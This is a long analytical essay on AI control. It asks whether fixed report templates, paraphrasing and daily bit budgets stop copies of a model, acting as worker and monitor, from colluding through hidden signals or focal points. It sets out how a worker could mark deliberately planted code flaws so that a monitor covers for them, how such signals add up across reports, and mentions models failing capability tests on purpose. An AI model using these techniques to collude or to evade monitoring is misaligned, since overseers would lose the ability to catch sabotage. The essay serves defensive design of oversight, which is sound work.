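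Another reason for caution is that Tailor's named models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested whether models unintentionally reveal a secret in their instructions when they write about something else. In two model families, leakage was low or absent at small sizes and rose sharply between 8 and 12 billion parameters. Leading models are far more capable, and may send and read signals that Tailor's models could not.

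In that study, short jokes revealed nothing because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. When the jokes ran to about 450 words, readers choosing between two possible secrets picked the right one 72% of the time for one model and 70% for another, compared with 50% by chance. Short, predictable outputs can therefore be safe even without a rule, but only while the model has no reason to vary them.

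Tailor's tasks were also purpose-built, and the adaptive signals came from a search over prepared strategies, not from models that had their own reason to collude. A real code review involves long files, test results and earlier messages, which could all offer more choices. The experiments therefore don't show how much two capable copies could communicate through a fixed schema in ordinary work.

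If a format allows only one output, no model can use it to signal, however capable. Rewriting a model's output offers no comparable guarantee, because its success depends on how well the rewriter understands the text and where the sender has put the signal.

### When to use which

A fixed schema should work better than rewriting when the task has few correct outputs and the designer can list the permitted values in advance, as with a verdict or a short status report. A program can then reject any value not on the list without understanding the content, which also restricts signals that nobody thought to test for. Rewriting such a report would add little protection and might introduce a wrong number.

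Rewriting is more useful when the reader needs an explanation that a list of values can't supply, such as the free text in OpenAI's format for code review. Enforcing the format doesn't affect how that text is worded, but a rewriter could remove some of the signals in it. With either method, the reviewer can still signal by choosing which minor flaws to mention.

Schemas and rewriters both work poorly on the code itself. No schema can list every acceptable program, and rewriting code safely requires understanding the software well enough to tell, for instance, which two steps can be swapped. An automatic formatter can standardize the spacing but not the choice between two sound solutions.

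A developer can combine the methods by having an unrelated model rewrite the free text and then having a program check the whole report against the template. The check should come last. Tailor treats any later unchecked change, even a correction by a human reviewer, as a serious design flaw because it could bring back the choices that the check removed.

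## How much signalling collusion needs

Limiting how much models can signal protects people only if it also reduces collusion, and that depends on how much information the collusion requires. A model needs many bits to pass on content, such as instructions for exploiting a bug, but it may need only a few to recognize a willing partner. Two models need no message if they can both act on a cue they already see. A strict format therefore makes it much harder to pass on content and somewhat harder to recognize a partner, but it does almost nothing to prevent collusion on a shared cue.

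Computer security has a similar distinction. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) separates systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if information leaks at a high enough rate.

### Passing on content

Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 post, *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, describes hypothetical models that write code for an operating system and use its documentation to pass other models hidden instructions for exploiting its bugs. If text can carry at most 2 hidden bits per kilobyte, and a model can read at most 100 kilobytes at once, the model can receive at most 200 hidden bits at a time. That rules out any attack whose instructions are longer. At Sivan and Tsodyks's rate of 40 bits per clause, 200 bits is about five clauses of ordinary speech.

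The format greatly affects how many reports the models would need to send 200 bits. The wording of the free-prose refund report could carry about 84 bits, so three reports would be enough. The review template leaves 3.6 bits open per report, so the models would need 56 reports. The sorted version leaves 1 bit, so they would need 200.

Limiting the rate of hidden signalling works better against long messages than short ones. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a way to detect a server that smuggles out a model's weights in its responses. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. Leaks that slow could be impractical for stealing the weights, but they can still carry small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 128-bit key would take about 4,300 tokens, or a few pages of text, while a terabyte of weights would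 take about 270 trillion.

A receiver that can work out most of the content for itself might need less signalling. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model asked a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem. With those 10 bits of answers, it solved 23–72% of the problems on easier tests that only stronger models had solved before, and 7–38% of those on harder tests. But on most tests it did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from thinking again rather than from the 10 bits. On a set of school mathematics problems, for instance, it solved 23% with the stronger model's answers and 19% with its own.

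Copies of a model have the same abilities, so a worker would rarely need to teach the monitor a skill. It would mainly need to pass on facts about the case, such as where the flaw is and what excuse to give for it. Those facts might take tens of bits rather than thousands, and the worker could encode them in a few reports if the template is loose.

### Recognizing a partner

If the monitor in the refund example will cover for a deliberate flaw, the worker needs only 1 bit to tell it that the flaw is deliberate. Roger and Greenblatt argue in their post that, in the worst case, 1 bit may also be enough for models to coordinate a sudden takeover, so a small capacity does not make that case safe.

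One bit can be enough for collusion when the models already agree on everything else. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers a program that processes a customer's confidential data and sends its owner a bill. An ordinary program that leaks data through the amount of the bill has no reason to choose the most damaging fact, but a program that reasons about its owner's interests might. If the program and its owner can both tell that the most valuable fact is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, the bill only has to convey yes or no, because the owner already knows which question it answers.

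Schroeder de Witt concludes that limiting capacity also limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not choose strategically what to leak, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the capacity is smaller than the information in that fact. The last condition can be very hard to meet. If 1% of the flaws in the worker's code are deliberate, learning whether a given flaw is deliberate provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. A template that leaves 1 bit open therefore gives the worker about twelve times the capacity it needs.

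But a small capacity makes recognition unreliable. Suppose most reports come from honest workers that don't know about the signal and pick each of *M* options equally often. If one option is the signal, an honest report will match it by chance 1 time in *M*. With two options, half of honest reports look like the signal.

Suppose the monitor reviews 1,000 flawed changes, 10 of them deliberately flawed. The workers behind those 10 always send the signal, and the other 990 are honest mistakes.

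| Options (*M*) | Capacity | Chance of an honest match | Honest matches among 990 | Share of all matches that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 | 495 | 2% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1 in 16 | about 62 | 14% |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 | 91% |

With two options, a monitor that approved every match would let through 495 honest mistakes along with the 10 deliberate flaws it was trying to protect. Engineers would find many of those mistakes and might replace the monitor. A false alarm would be far worse for models planning a takeover. Roger and Greenblatt note in their post that it could lead to openly harmful behaviour. Developers would punish this heavily in adversarial training, where they put models in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

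The reply is weaker if honest workers favour some options over others. Suppose a severity score of 3 or 4 would be fair, but honest workers give a 3 in 99% of cases. The template still has a capacity of 1 bit, but if colluding models use 4 as their signal, an honest worker matches it by chance only 1 time in 100, and about half of the matches in the example would be deliberate. An even spread is the best case for the defender, because with any other spread at least one option has a chance-match rate below 1 in *M*, and colluding models could use that option.

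The number of bits needed also depends on who writes the honest reports. If every worker is a copy of one model with the same disposition to signal, each can avoid the signal when its work is honest, so the monitor sees no chance matches and 1 bit is enough. The reply therefore works better when the reports come from a mix of models, or when only a few copies collude, than when one colluding model writes everything. It also assumes that the monitor loses something by approving honest mistakes that match the signal by chance. Otherwise, the monitor can tolerate many such matches.

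### Acting on a shared cue

Pricing offers the clearest evidence of collusion without hidden signals. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models as sellers in simulated markets with two or three competitors. Some models kept prices above the competitive level without explicit agreement. Reading their reasoning was not a sufficient safeguard, because the model whose stated reasoning best matched how it set prices also overcharged.

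A stricter format would hardly help in such a market, because sellers can respond to each other's prices, which they have to publish anyway. Requiring prices in whole cents would remove some room for hidden signals but leave the high prices in place.

In a code review, the flaw itself can be the cue. The monitor has to see the code, so no template for the worker's report can hide the flaw from it. Rivera and colleagues' monitors needed no signal because training had taught them what to cover for. Without such training, both copies would have to independently choose the same flaws to let through.

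Differences between the models might make that less likely. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion between pricing agents survives when the agents differ, as real firms' agents usually do. Copies of the same model share weights, so they differ less than rival firms' agents, but a worker and a monitor still have different instructions and see different information.

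### How small messages add up

Small capacities add up over many reports, and Tailor's composition theorem limits the total. As in Tailor's lower bound, *S* is the secret, and the reader already knows *A* and *R*. Let *E*ₜ be message number *t*, and suppose that it adds at most *b*ₜ bits about *S* for a reader who has seen all the earlier messages:

*I*(*S*; *E*ₜ | *A*, *R*, *E*₁, …, *E*ₜ₋₁) ≤ *b*ₜ.

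Then all the messages together reveal at most *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … bits. If each report can carry at most 1 bit, 10,000 reports can carry up to 10,000 bits, or about 250 clauses of ordinary speech, which is plenty for detailed instructions.

The limit for each message has to take account of the earlier ones. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding up the limits for single messages underestimates how much a sender can reveal. The sender learns one private yes-or-no fact in each round and sends one of two messages, the first of which normally occurs twice as often as the second. If the sender keeps to those frequencies to avoid suspicion, a single message can reveal at most 0.459 bits about that round's fact. Two rounds can reveal 1.099 bits, more than twice as much, because the second message can also carry information about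 the first fact. Counting the possible messages avoids this problem, because two choices between two messages allow four combinations, which can carry at most 2 bits however the sender uses them. A developer should therefore add up the capacity of each message, calculated this way, rather than the leaks measured for each message separately.

Very small leaks add up over many messages. Pandey and colleagues also had a small model read incident records and choose one of 16 routes for each. When they reduced every message to a canonical form of the chosen route, each message could reveal at most 0.028 bits about a private yes-or-no fact in the record. The remaining leak comes from routing errors, which a sender could make on purpose. If 10,000 messages each leaked that much about a different fact, they would reveal 280 bits in total.

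A single reader can receive 10,000 bits from 10,000 reports only if it sees them all, remembers them and knows their order. If 10,000 separate copies each review one report, each receives 1 bit. If one copy reads all the reports in shuffled order and can't recover the original order, it learns only how many contained a given option. That count is between 0 and 10,000, so it carries at most log₂ 10,001, or about 13.3 bits. Real reports would be harder to shuffle, because file names and dates could reveal the order.

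The sender must also keep track of its message from one report to the next. If separate workers without shared memory write the reports, none of them has a record of which part of the message the others have already sent. They could follow a rule, such as using the report's number to choose which bit to send, but each would need both the rule and the message.

### A budget in bits per day

Since bits add up, a developer could limit the total by capping the bits sent per day. At 2 bits per day, two models would need 100 days to exchange 200 bits and almost 14 years to exchange 10,000. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that enforces such a limit on an agent's outgoing messages. Each destination has an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a set rate. When the allowance runs out, the system delays or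 blocks further suspicious messages. Metere doesn't aim to stop every hidden bit, because an agent can always leak one by choosing whether to send a message.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest finding a safe limit on leaked bits by experiment. Developers would train models to attempt the dangerous task while communicating openly in as few bits as possible. If the models exchanged a million bits in three days and still found no way to break into a secure operating system, a defended channel that leaks a million bits in a year is probably tolerable for that threat. The test is reliable only if the models try their hardest, and a model could fail on purpose to get a higher limit.

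A daily budget offers little protection against recognition, which may take only one bit on the first day. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that a channel can be unsafe even if its long-run rate is zero. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero, but a 4-bit message still arrives intact after 15 units. They proposed a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a message a system may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. For the refund monitor, a developer might require that no worker can convey even one bit within a day with more than 60% accuracy, which is much stricter than a limit of 2 bits per day.

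A budget also has to cover all channels together. A guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government manuals on computer security, describes limiting each covert channel to a preset rate. It also advises considering channels together, although the government's own criteria did not require this. Five template fields that each leave 1 bit open add up to 5 bits per report. Under a system like Metere's, one worker reporting to three monitors may also have three allowances.

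A small budget, such as 2 bits per day, is hard to reconcile with ordinary work. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the Codex reviewer ruled on 720 requests. If only 20 of them were borderline, its verdicts could carry 20 bits, or ten days' allowance. The budget would suit a system that produces a few important outputs better than one that reviews code all day. Enforcing it also requires counting the bits. Metere's system estimates them from features such as long strings of random-looking characters, so it would probably miss a signal sent by choosing between two sound plans.

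### Memory and repeated contact

If the same two models keep meeting and both remember earlier reports, a daily limit on signalling slows their communication but doesn't cap the total. If the developer erases the receiver's memory every night, the receiver can never hold more than one day's signals unless it can leave notes for itself, so any notes need their own limit.

Repeated contact also weakens the reply that honest reports can match a signal by chance. With two options, an honest report matches the signal half the time, but ten honest reports in a row all match only 1 time in 1,024. A monitor that knows ten reports came from the same worker can therefore recognize a partner as reliably as it could from a single report with 1,024 options. The models could also use early reports to agree on what later ones will mean, or learn from past verdicts which signals worked.

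Memory can support collusion without hidden signals too. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models with persistent memory divided markets among themselves without communicating directly. A firm that remembers its rivals' past choices can stay out of their markets as long as they stay out of its own.

A developer can reduce these effects by randomly assigning each report to a fresh monitor with no record of earlier reports. But a monitor without memory can't detect that one worker keeps making the same odd choice. Another system, preferably not a copy of the worker or the monitor, would have to keep the records and look for such patterns.

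## Focal points: how separate copies can agree without communicating

Critics of standardized formats argue that a common template makes it easier for copies to agree on what a signal means. In the refund example, the worker and the monitor have to agree by guessing, because they have never exchanged a message. If every report goes to a fresh monitor, they also have no past cases to learn from.

Suppose the worker tries to mark a flaw as deliberate. It must choose a place in the report for the mark, such as the order of two sentences, and which of the two settings there means "deliberate". If free prose offers 40 such places, there are 80 possible codes, and a worker and a monitor that each pick one at random will agree 1 time in 80. If a template leaves only five places, there are 10 codes, and they will agree 1 time in 10. The template cuts the capacity from 40 bits to 5 but makes agreement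 eight times as likely.

Even 1 time in 10 would rarely be good enough. If the worker gains *G* when the monitor lets the flaw through and loses *L* when the monitor reports it, and the two agree on the code with probability *p*, then the attempt pays only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the worker would lose nine times as much from a report as it would gain from success, *p* has to exceed 90%. Copies that choose codes at random will not reach that threshold, so they need a reason to choose the same one.

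### Schelling's post office

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In Steelman's 2005 interview *Thomas Schelling*, he traced the idea to a road trip with two college friends. One of them got out in San Antonio to buy food, and Schelling had to move the car. One-way streets kept him away for ten minutes, and by then his friend had gone. They found each other, and the three of them then spent an afternoon thinking separately about where they would meet if they lost each other in another city.

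The three travellers wanted a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could direct them to, and that public transport reaches. That left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three chose the post office. Before the trip, each had given his mother a list of cities where he would look for mail, and a traveller's mail waits at the main post office.

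Schelling's better-known example shows that a focal point can disappear. In the 1950s he asked people, many of them students at Yale, where they would meet someone in New York if they could not confer beforehand. A large share chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. Most students in New England then went to single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, and their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer when Schelling asked them. They no longer had the experience that had made the station an obvious choice.

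### Names for the options

Shared experience helps only if people can refer to the same options. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, imagine four people around a table with four identical objects on it. Each person chooses an object without speaking, and each gets $12 if all four choose the same one. "The one on my left" doesn't help, because it means a different object to each person. They can only choose at random, so they succeed 1 time in 64.

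If one of the objects looks different from the other three, everyone can choose it, even if nobody has seen such an object before. With two objects of one kind and two of another, the players can succeed 1 time in 8 if they all consider the same kind more prominent and choose only between those two objects. Otherwise, they succeed 1 time in 64. Distinct labels therefore don't guarantee agreement. More labels create more candidates for the obvious choice, and the players also need a shared ranking of the labels. For example, most people consider "heads" more prominent than "tails".

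Players who meet repeatedly can make up for missing labels. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses games in which players use precedents as focal points, and *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains the simplest cases. Two players who have common names for the options can match at once, but players who don't must begin by choosing at random. With three options, they match in the first round 1 time in 3, and then they repeat their choice. If they miss, they both choose the one remaining option in the second round. With two options, a miss leaves one player on each, so neither option stands out. The players have to keep choosing at random until they match, which takes two rounds on average.

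A common template gives every copy the same names for the options, such as "the third field" or "severity 4", so the copies don't need any rounds to tell the options apart. This matters most for copies without memory, which can't build on precedents because every report is their first round.

Players may not need a name for every option. *Coordination and Learning with a Partial Language* (Blume, 1998) showed that players can express new things by relying on a structure they all know, even if they start without a common language. A severity scale has such a structure. If two copies read a 1 as "honest slip", the order of the scale suggests that a 5 means the opposite, even though no earlier case has established it.

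*An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) found that people learned as the theory recommends when the task was simple and they had little information, but that complexity and irrelevant information hindered them. One of the main purposes of a report template is to remove irrelevant information, so a template that makes a report easier for the engineer to read could also make it easier for two copies to settle on a code.

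This theory has limits even for perfectly rational players, because shared names for the options don't always settle which one to choose. Goyal and Janssen point out that two players who have just matched could sensibly repeat their choices or alternate between the two options. If one repeats and the other alternates, they fail to match. The players can't work out which to do by reason alone, so they need an earlier convention, and Goyal and Janssen conclude that some conventions must already exist before others can emerge. Copies may have such a convention in their weights, which probably lead them to resolve many ambiguities in the same way.

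The other point favours templates. Haller and Crawford's players without labels have no common names, but copies that write free prose share a language, so "the first word of the report" identifies the same place for both of them without a template. A template adds labels to the many they already have, and theory doesn't establish how much difference the extra ones make.

### Testing models on questions for people

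In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) measured how often models agree without communicating. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010). Bardsley's team had asked people in Amsterdam 14 of the questions and people in Nottingham the other 14. The options for one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

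The questions came with three instructions. Under "pick", the model chose an option. Under "guess", it guessed what a partner had chosen. Under "coordinate", it and its partner both earned points if they chose the same option. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options.

The coincidence rate is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the sample are the same. If there are *n* answers and *m*ⱼ of them chose option *j*, then

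coincidence rate = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1),

where the sum runs over all the options. If 60 of 90 answers are "Saturday night" and 30 are "Friday lunchtime", for instance, the rate is (60 × 59 + 30 × 29) / (90 × 89), or about 55%. Aharon and colleagues multiply this rate by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 on any question. With five options, 55% becomes 2.75, and perfect agreement scores 5.

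These are the average scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama (three versions with 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (two versions with 72 billion):

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
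| Nottingham | guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of Llama, Qwen and two OpenAI models, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed with each other more often. Aharon and colleagues write that people still did better than single families in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate", but in the scores above, people beat only Qwen, only under "coordinate", and by very little. The safer conclusion is that models of one family agree about as often as people do when both are trying to agree.

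On a question with five options, Llama's best average of 2.50 corresponds to a coincidence rate of 50%, well short of what a cautious colluder would need. Copies of a single model would probably agree more often than different versions of Llama, which have different weights.

### Where the agreement comes from

People agreed much more when they tried to. In Nottingham, their score rose from 1.20 under "pick" to 2.18 under "coordinate", while Llama's rose only from 2.21 to 2.50. The models already agreed without trying, which suggests that much of their agreement comes from common habits rather than from working out what a partner would expect. On one question, about which prize to win, the pooled models agreed slightly more under "pick" (2.80) than under "coordinate" (2.71). People scored 4.33 when coordinating on that question because nearly all of them chose money, whereas the models most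 often chose chocolate.

The models did worst where the obvious answer depended on culture. Most people asked to coordinate on a time of the week chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. People trying to guess which year a partner would pick from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number among them.

A short instruction could change this. When the researchers told the models to decide as a person from Nottingham would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night, and their score under "coordinate" reached 4.74, a coincidence rate of about 95%. The options were the same as before, but a sentence that every model read made one option stand out. A template is also text that every copy reads, so it could have the same effect.

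Aharon and colleagues varied how long OpenAI's open models reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning did not help the models agree, and sometimes made agreement worse. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two, often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. With the cultural instruction, it sometimes chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, instead of 2000.

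Always choosing the first option is a poor way to coordinate when the order of the options changes. If a model does this on a question with five options, and the three random orders begin with different options, its 90 answers divide equally among three options and its coincidence rate is only 33%. With a fixed order, the rate would be 100%. The experiment therefore probably understates how often such models would agree on a template that always lists its values in the same order. The lower rate under random orders is also a reason to shuffle those values.

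Models may settle on different focal points from the people who check them. When the researchers mixed the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B on the Nottingham questions, the score under "coordinate" was 0.87 lower than for people alone. An engineer who looks for signals where a person would put them may therefore look in the wrong places.

### Why a common default is not yet a signal

To signal, two copies have to agree on what a particular choice means, and a high coincidence rate alone doesn't ensure that. In the earlier example, honest workers gave a severity score of 3 in 99% of cases, although a 4 would also have been fair. Two such workers agree 98% of the time, but the monitor can't infer anything from a 3. Aharon and colleagues did not test whether copies agree on what a choice means.

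A shared default may still help the copies agree on a code. If both know that a 3 is normal, the rare 4 is the natural choice for an unusual message, just as the one different object on the table was for Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's players. The default reduces two possible codes to one likely code. The monitor would still need to treat the 4 as a message rather than an honest judgement that the problem is worse than usual.

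In tests, models have agreed less often on codes than on simple choices. The literature review *Schelling Coordination in LLMs* reports that GPT-4 matched almost perfectly when choosing heads or tails, and that models choosing a whole number agreed about half the time. Motwani and colleagues tested whether two instances of GPT-4 could separately settle on the same way to encode messages. The instances succeeded in 40% or 56% of simple cases and about 20% or 16% of complex ones, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's answers.

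Newer models can do better when the messages suggest a reading. Dineen and colleagues found that agents' prior expectations gave them a clear initial advantage in reading short lists of messages with a natural order, such as kinds of weather or times of day, but not in reading compass directions or inspection messages. A severity scale resembles the weather list, since it runs from mild to serious. Alphabetized file names also have an order, but it doesn't suggest which end would mean "deliberate".

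### What copies share beyond the obvious

Bardsley and colleagues compared two explanations of how people find focal points. In the first, each person predicts what others would choose without much thought and chooses the same. In the second, which economists call team reasoning, each person asks what the two of them should do as a pair instead of reasoning individually. One of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported prediction, so people may use both.

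Copies that rely on prediction have an advantage over Schelling's friends, who had to imagine each other's thoughts. A copy can predict another copy's choice by considering what it would choose itself. This is only reliable if the two are in similar situations. Every player in Aharon and colleagues' games received the same question, but the worker and the monitor have different instructions and jobs, so an option that stands out to a model writing a report may not stand out to a model reading one.

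Copies might also share associations that people can't see. Cloud and colleagues found evidence of this in a study of what they call subliminal learning, published in *Nature* in 2026. They told a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A program discarded every list that broke a strict format, which allowed up to ten whole numbers from 0 to 999 and no words. They then trained a second model on the remaining lists. This training raised how often the second model named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to about 60%. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same weights.

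This result is evidence that a strict format alone doesn't stop hidden influence. But the format in this experiment restricted only syntax. Ten free choices among a thousand numbers can carry about 100 bits, far more than the refund report template allows. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a trait could pass through a format that permits only a few outputs.

It is also weak evidence about what a monitor could learn by reading. As in Gisler and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases, the trait passed through training, which changed the second model's weights. Cloud and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that if two models start from the same weights, a small training step on the first model's outputs moves the second towards the first, whatever the outputs are about. A monitor's weights don't change when it reads a report, so no such step takes place. When they put the number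 lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the trait, even though it shared weights with the model that wrote the lists.

The risk is greater if a company trains its monitor on the worker's reports, perhaps to improve the monitor. The reports could then change the monitor's dispositions even if the two models never agreed on a code. A fixed format would help only to the extent that it reduced the total information in those reports.

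### Agreeing in a game and agreeing to collude

Aharon and colleagues told each model that it had a partner, listed the options and promised points for a match, whereas a worker that corrects refund code receives no such instructions. To collude through a focal point, the worker would have to be inclined to collude, suspect that the monitor was too, and recognise which of its many choices could serve as a signal. *Schelling Coordination in LLMs* concludes for similar reasons that the ability to coordinate is not by itself a safety risk, and recommends testing whether models can use it to pursue a strategic goal in realistic conditions. In one such test it describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded in coordinating in 31 of 3,903 attempts, or 0.8%.

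The two models' interests may also differ. If training rewards the monitor for every flaw it finds, the monitor gains by reporting the worker. Focal points work less well when players want different things. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics cite experiments by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich in which even a tiny difference in payoffs could cause large coordination failures.

However, models may cope with such differences better than people. Aharon and colleagues used a game in which two players separately divide a set of valuable disks between them. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Pairs of people earned 51 points between them on average, while pairs made up of a person and GPT-oss-120B earned about 61. The human partners also earned more with the larger version of the model, averaging 32 points with the 120-billion-parameter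 version and 19 with the 20-billion-parameter version.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a high score in a coordination game as a sign that models are colluding, but a weaker reason to ignore such scores when choosing a format, because a format has to protect people if the copies do want to collude. The 0.8% also comes from a single model much less capable than those now in use, and without a measure of how often the attempts would have matched by chance, it is hard to say how much of it was coordination.

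## Whether a shared format makes models choose alike

A common template might also help copies of a model agree without trying to. Models give many of the same answers by default, and if a template strengthens those defaults, copies that fill it in separately will match more often. That would happen only if the answer format affects which answer a model picks.

### The same question in chat and in JSON

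Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models the same 31 questions in ordinary chat and in JSON, a text format with named fields. Thirty of the questions had the form "Name a tree" or "Name a color", and the last was "Pick a word". The chat prompt ended with an instruction to reply in one word, and the JSON prompt ended with an instruction to put the word in a field called "word". Each model answered each question four times in each format, always in a new conversation. Because every question has many valid answers, changing the format could make the answers more or less alike but not less accurate.

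The models' answers were already alike in chat, and JSON made them more alike. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in chat and 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Two answers drawn at random from all the models' answers would both be "serendipity" about 17% of the time in chat (0.41²) and 41% in JSON (0.64²).

"Pick a word" was an extreme case. To compare all 31 questions, Parikh used a measure called surprisal, which is higher for answers that other models rarely give. If a share *q* of the other models' answers are the same as this one, then

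surprisal = −log₂ *q*,

so an answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. (A small correction keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.) The average fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 bits in JSON. That is the drop we would see if *q* rose from about 29% to about 33% for a typical answer, which is a real change but a modest one.

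In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer was the same in JSON as in chat, and less than 4% of the JSON answers were words that no model had given in chat. The other three categories had no strong favourite in chat. For insects, "ant" led in chat with 43%, and "butterfly" led in JSON with 60%.

The effect also varied between models. Only six of the 44 changed by more than chance could explain, and all six moved towards the most common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved furthest, from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Models that already gave the most common answer to most questions could not move much further towards it.

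### Formats that narrow answers and formats that don't

Parikh repeated the test with four other formats. XML puts a label in angle brackets before and after each item, YAML writes the label and a colon before it, and CSV lists items in rows with commas between them. In the fourth, the model just put its answer in square brackets.

| Format | Share choosing "serendipity" | Change in surprisal from chat (bits) | Different answers ÷ 4, within one model |
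|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 41% | – | 0.42 |
| JSON | 64% | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| XML | 59% | −0.23 | 0.40 |
| YAML | 65% | −0.09 | 0.42 |
| CSV | 52% | −0.09 | 0.43 |
| Square brackets | 41% | +0.13 | 0.43 |

The changes in surprisal are for only those models that used the requested format at least 90% of the time. Otherwise, models that failed to produce a format would have looked original. XML narrowed the answers about as much as JSON did. The changes for YAML and CSV could be due to chance, while square brackets made the answers significantly more varied.

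Sharing a format isn't enough to make models choose alike. Square brackets are as standardized as JSON, since every model received the same instruction and filled in the same slot, but they didn't have the same effect. Parikh suspects that the formats differ mainly because of training, in which models learn to use JSON and XML to call other programs but mostly just read YAML and CSV. However, all four data formats, including YAML and CSV, made "serendipity" more common, so the text that models learn from before that training may also contribute. Parikh has no settled explanation for the brackets. The instruction for each format had only one wording, so some of the differences could come from the wording.

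Enforcing the format had almost no effect beyond that of asking for it. For the 36 models whose providers could enforce a JSON template, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when Parikh asked for JSON, and 1.53 with enforcement. Nearly all the models already complied when asked, so enforcement had few outputs to rule out.

The fields in a template can matter as much as the data format. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a prompt that has a model list several candidate answers in JSON with a probability for each. This widens the range of answers the model offers, even though the output is still JSON. The permitted values also matter. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on the proposition that business model A is better than business model B, 20 times in each of three answer formats. GPT-4o mini almost always answered "no"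 when it had to choose between yes and no, but leaned towards "yes" when it gave a score on a five-point scale or a probability. Copies of that model would almost always agree on the yes-or-no version, but the answer format would have determined which answer they agreed on.

### Copies of one model

Most of the convergence in Parikh's study was between different models. The last column of the table shows the number of different answers a model gave in four attempts at a question, divided by four. The lowest possible value is 0.25, when all four answers are the same. The average fell only from 0.42 in chat to 0.39 in JSON, or from about 1.7 different answers to about 1.6.

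A shared format can make different models agree more often without increasing agreement between copies of the same model. When naming a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra chose mango in all 20 chat attempts and apple in all 20 JSON attempts. Two copies of Terra would have matched every time in either format, but JSON made Terra match most other models, which name apple.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured both kinds of matching. They asked 16 models 12 open questions, such as to name any city in the world, 50 times each. They also put the questions to about 300 people. These are the average coincidence rates:

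| Instruction | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match another player | 72% | 52% | 31% |

Copies of the same model choose alike much more often than different models do, so a shared format has less room to increase their agreement. Ballestero and colleagues asked for every answer in the same pair of XML-style tags, so their figures can't show how much the format contributed to agreement.

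Parikh's figures allow a rough estimate of how much JSON helps copies of a model choose the same answer, if we assume that every model always divides its answers between two options. Without JSON, a model gives 1.68 different answers in four attempts on average, so it must favour one option by about 75% to 25%, and two copies match about 62% of the time. With JSON, the average is 1.56, which implies a split of about 81% to 19%, and copies match about 70% of the time. JSON would therefore raise the match rate by about 7 percentage points. Real models divide their answers less neatly, so this only indicates the likely size of the effect.

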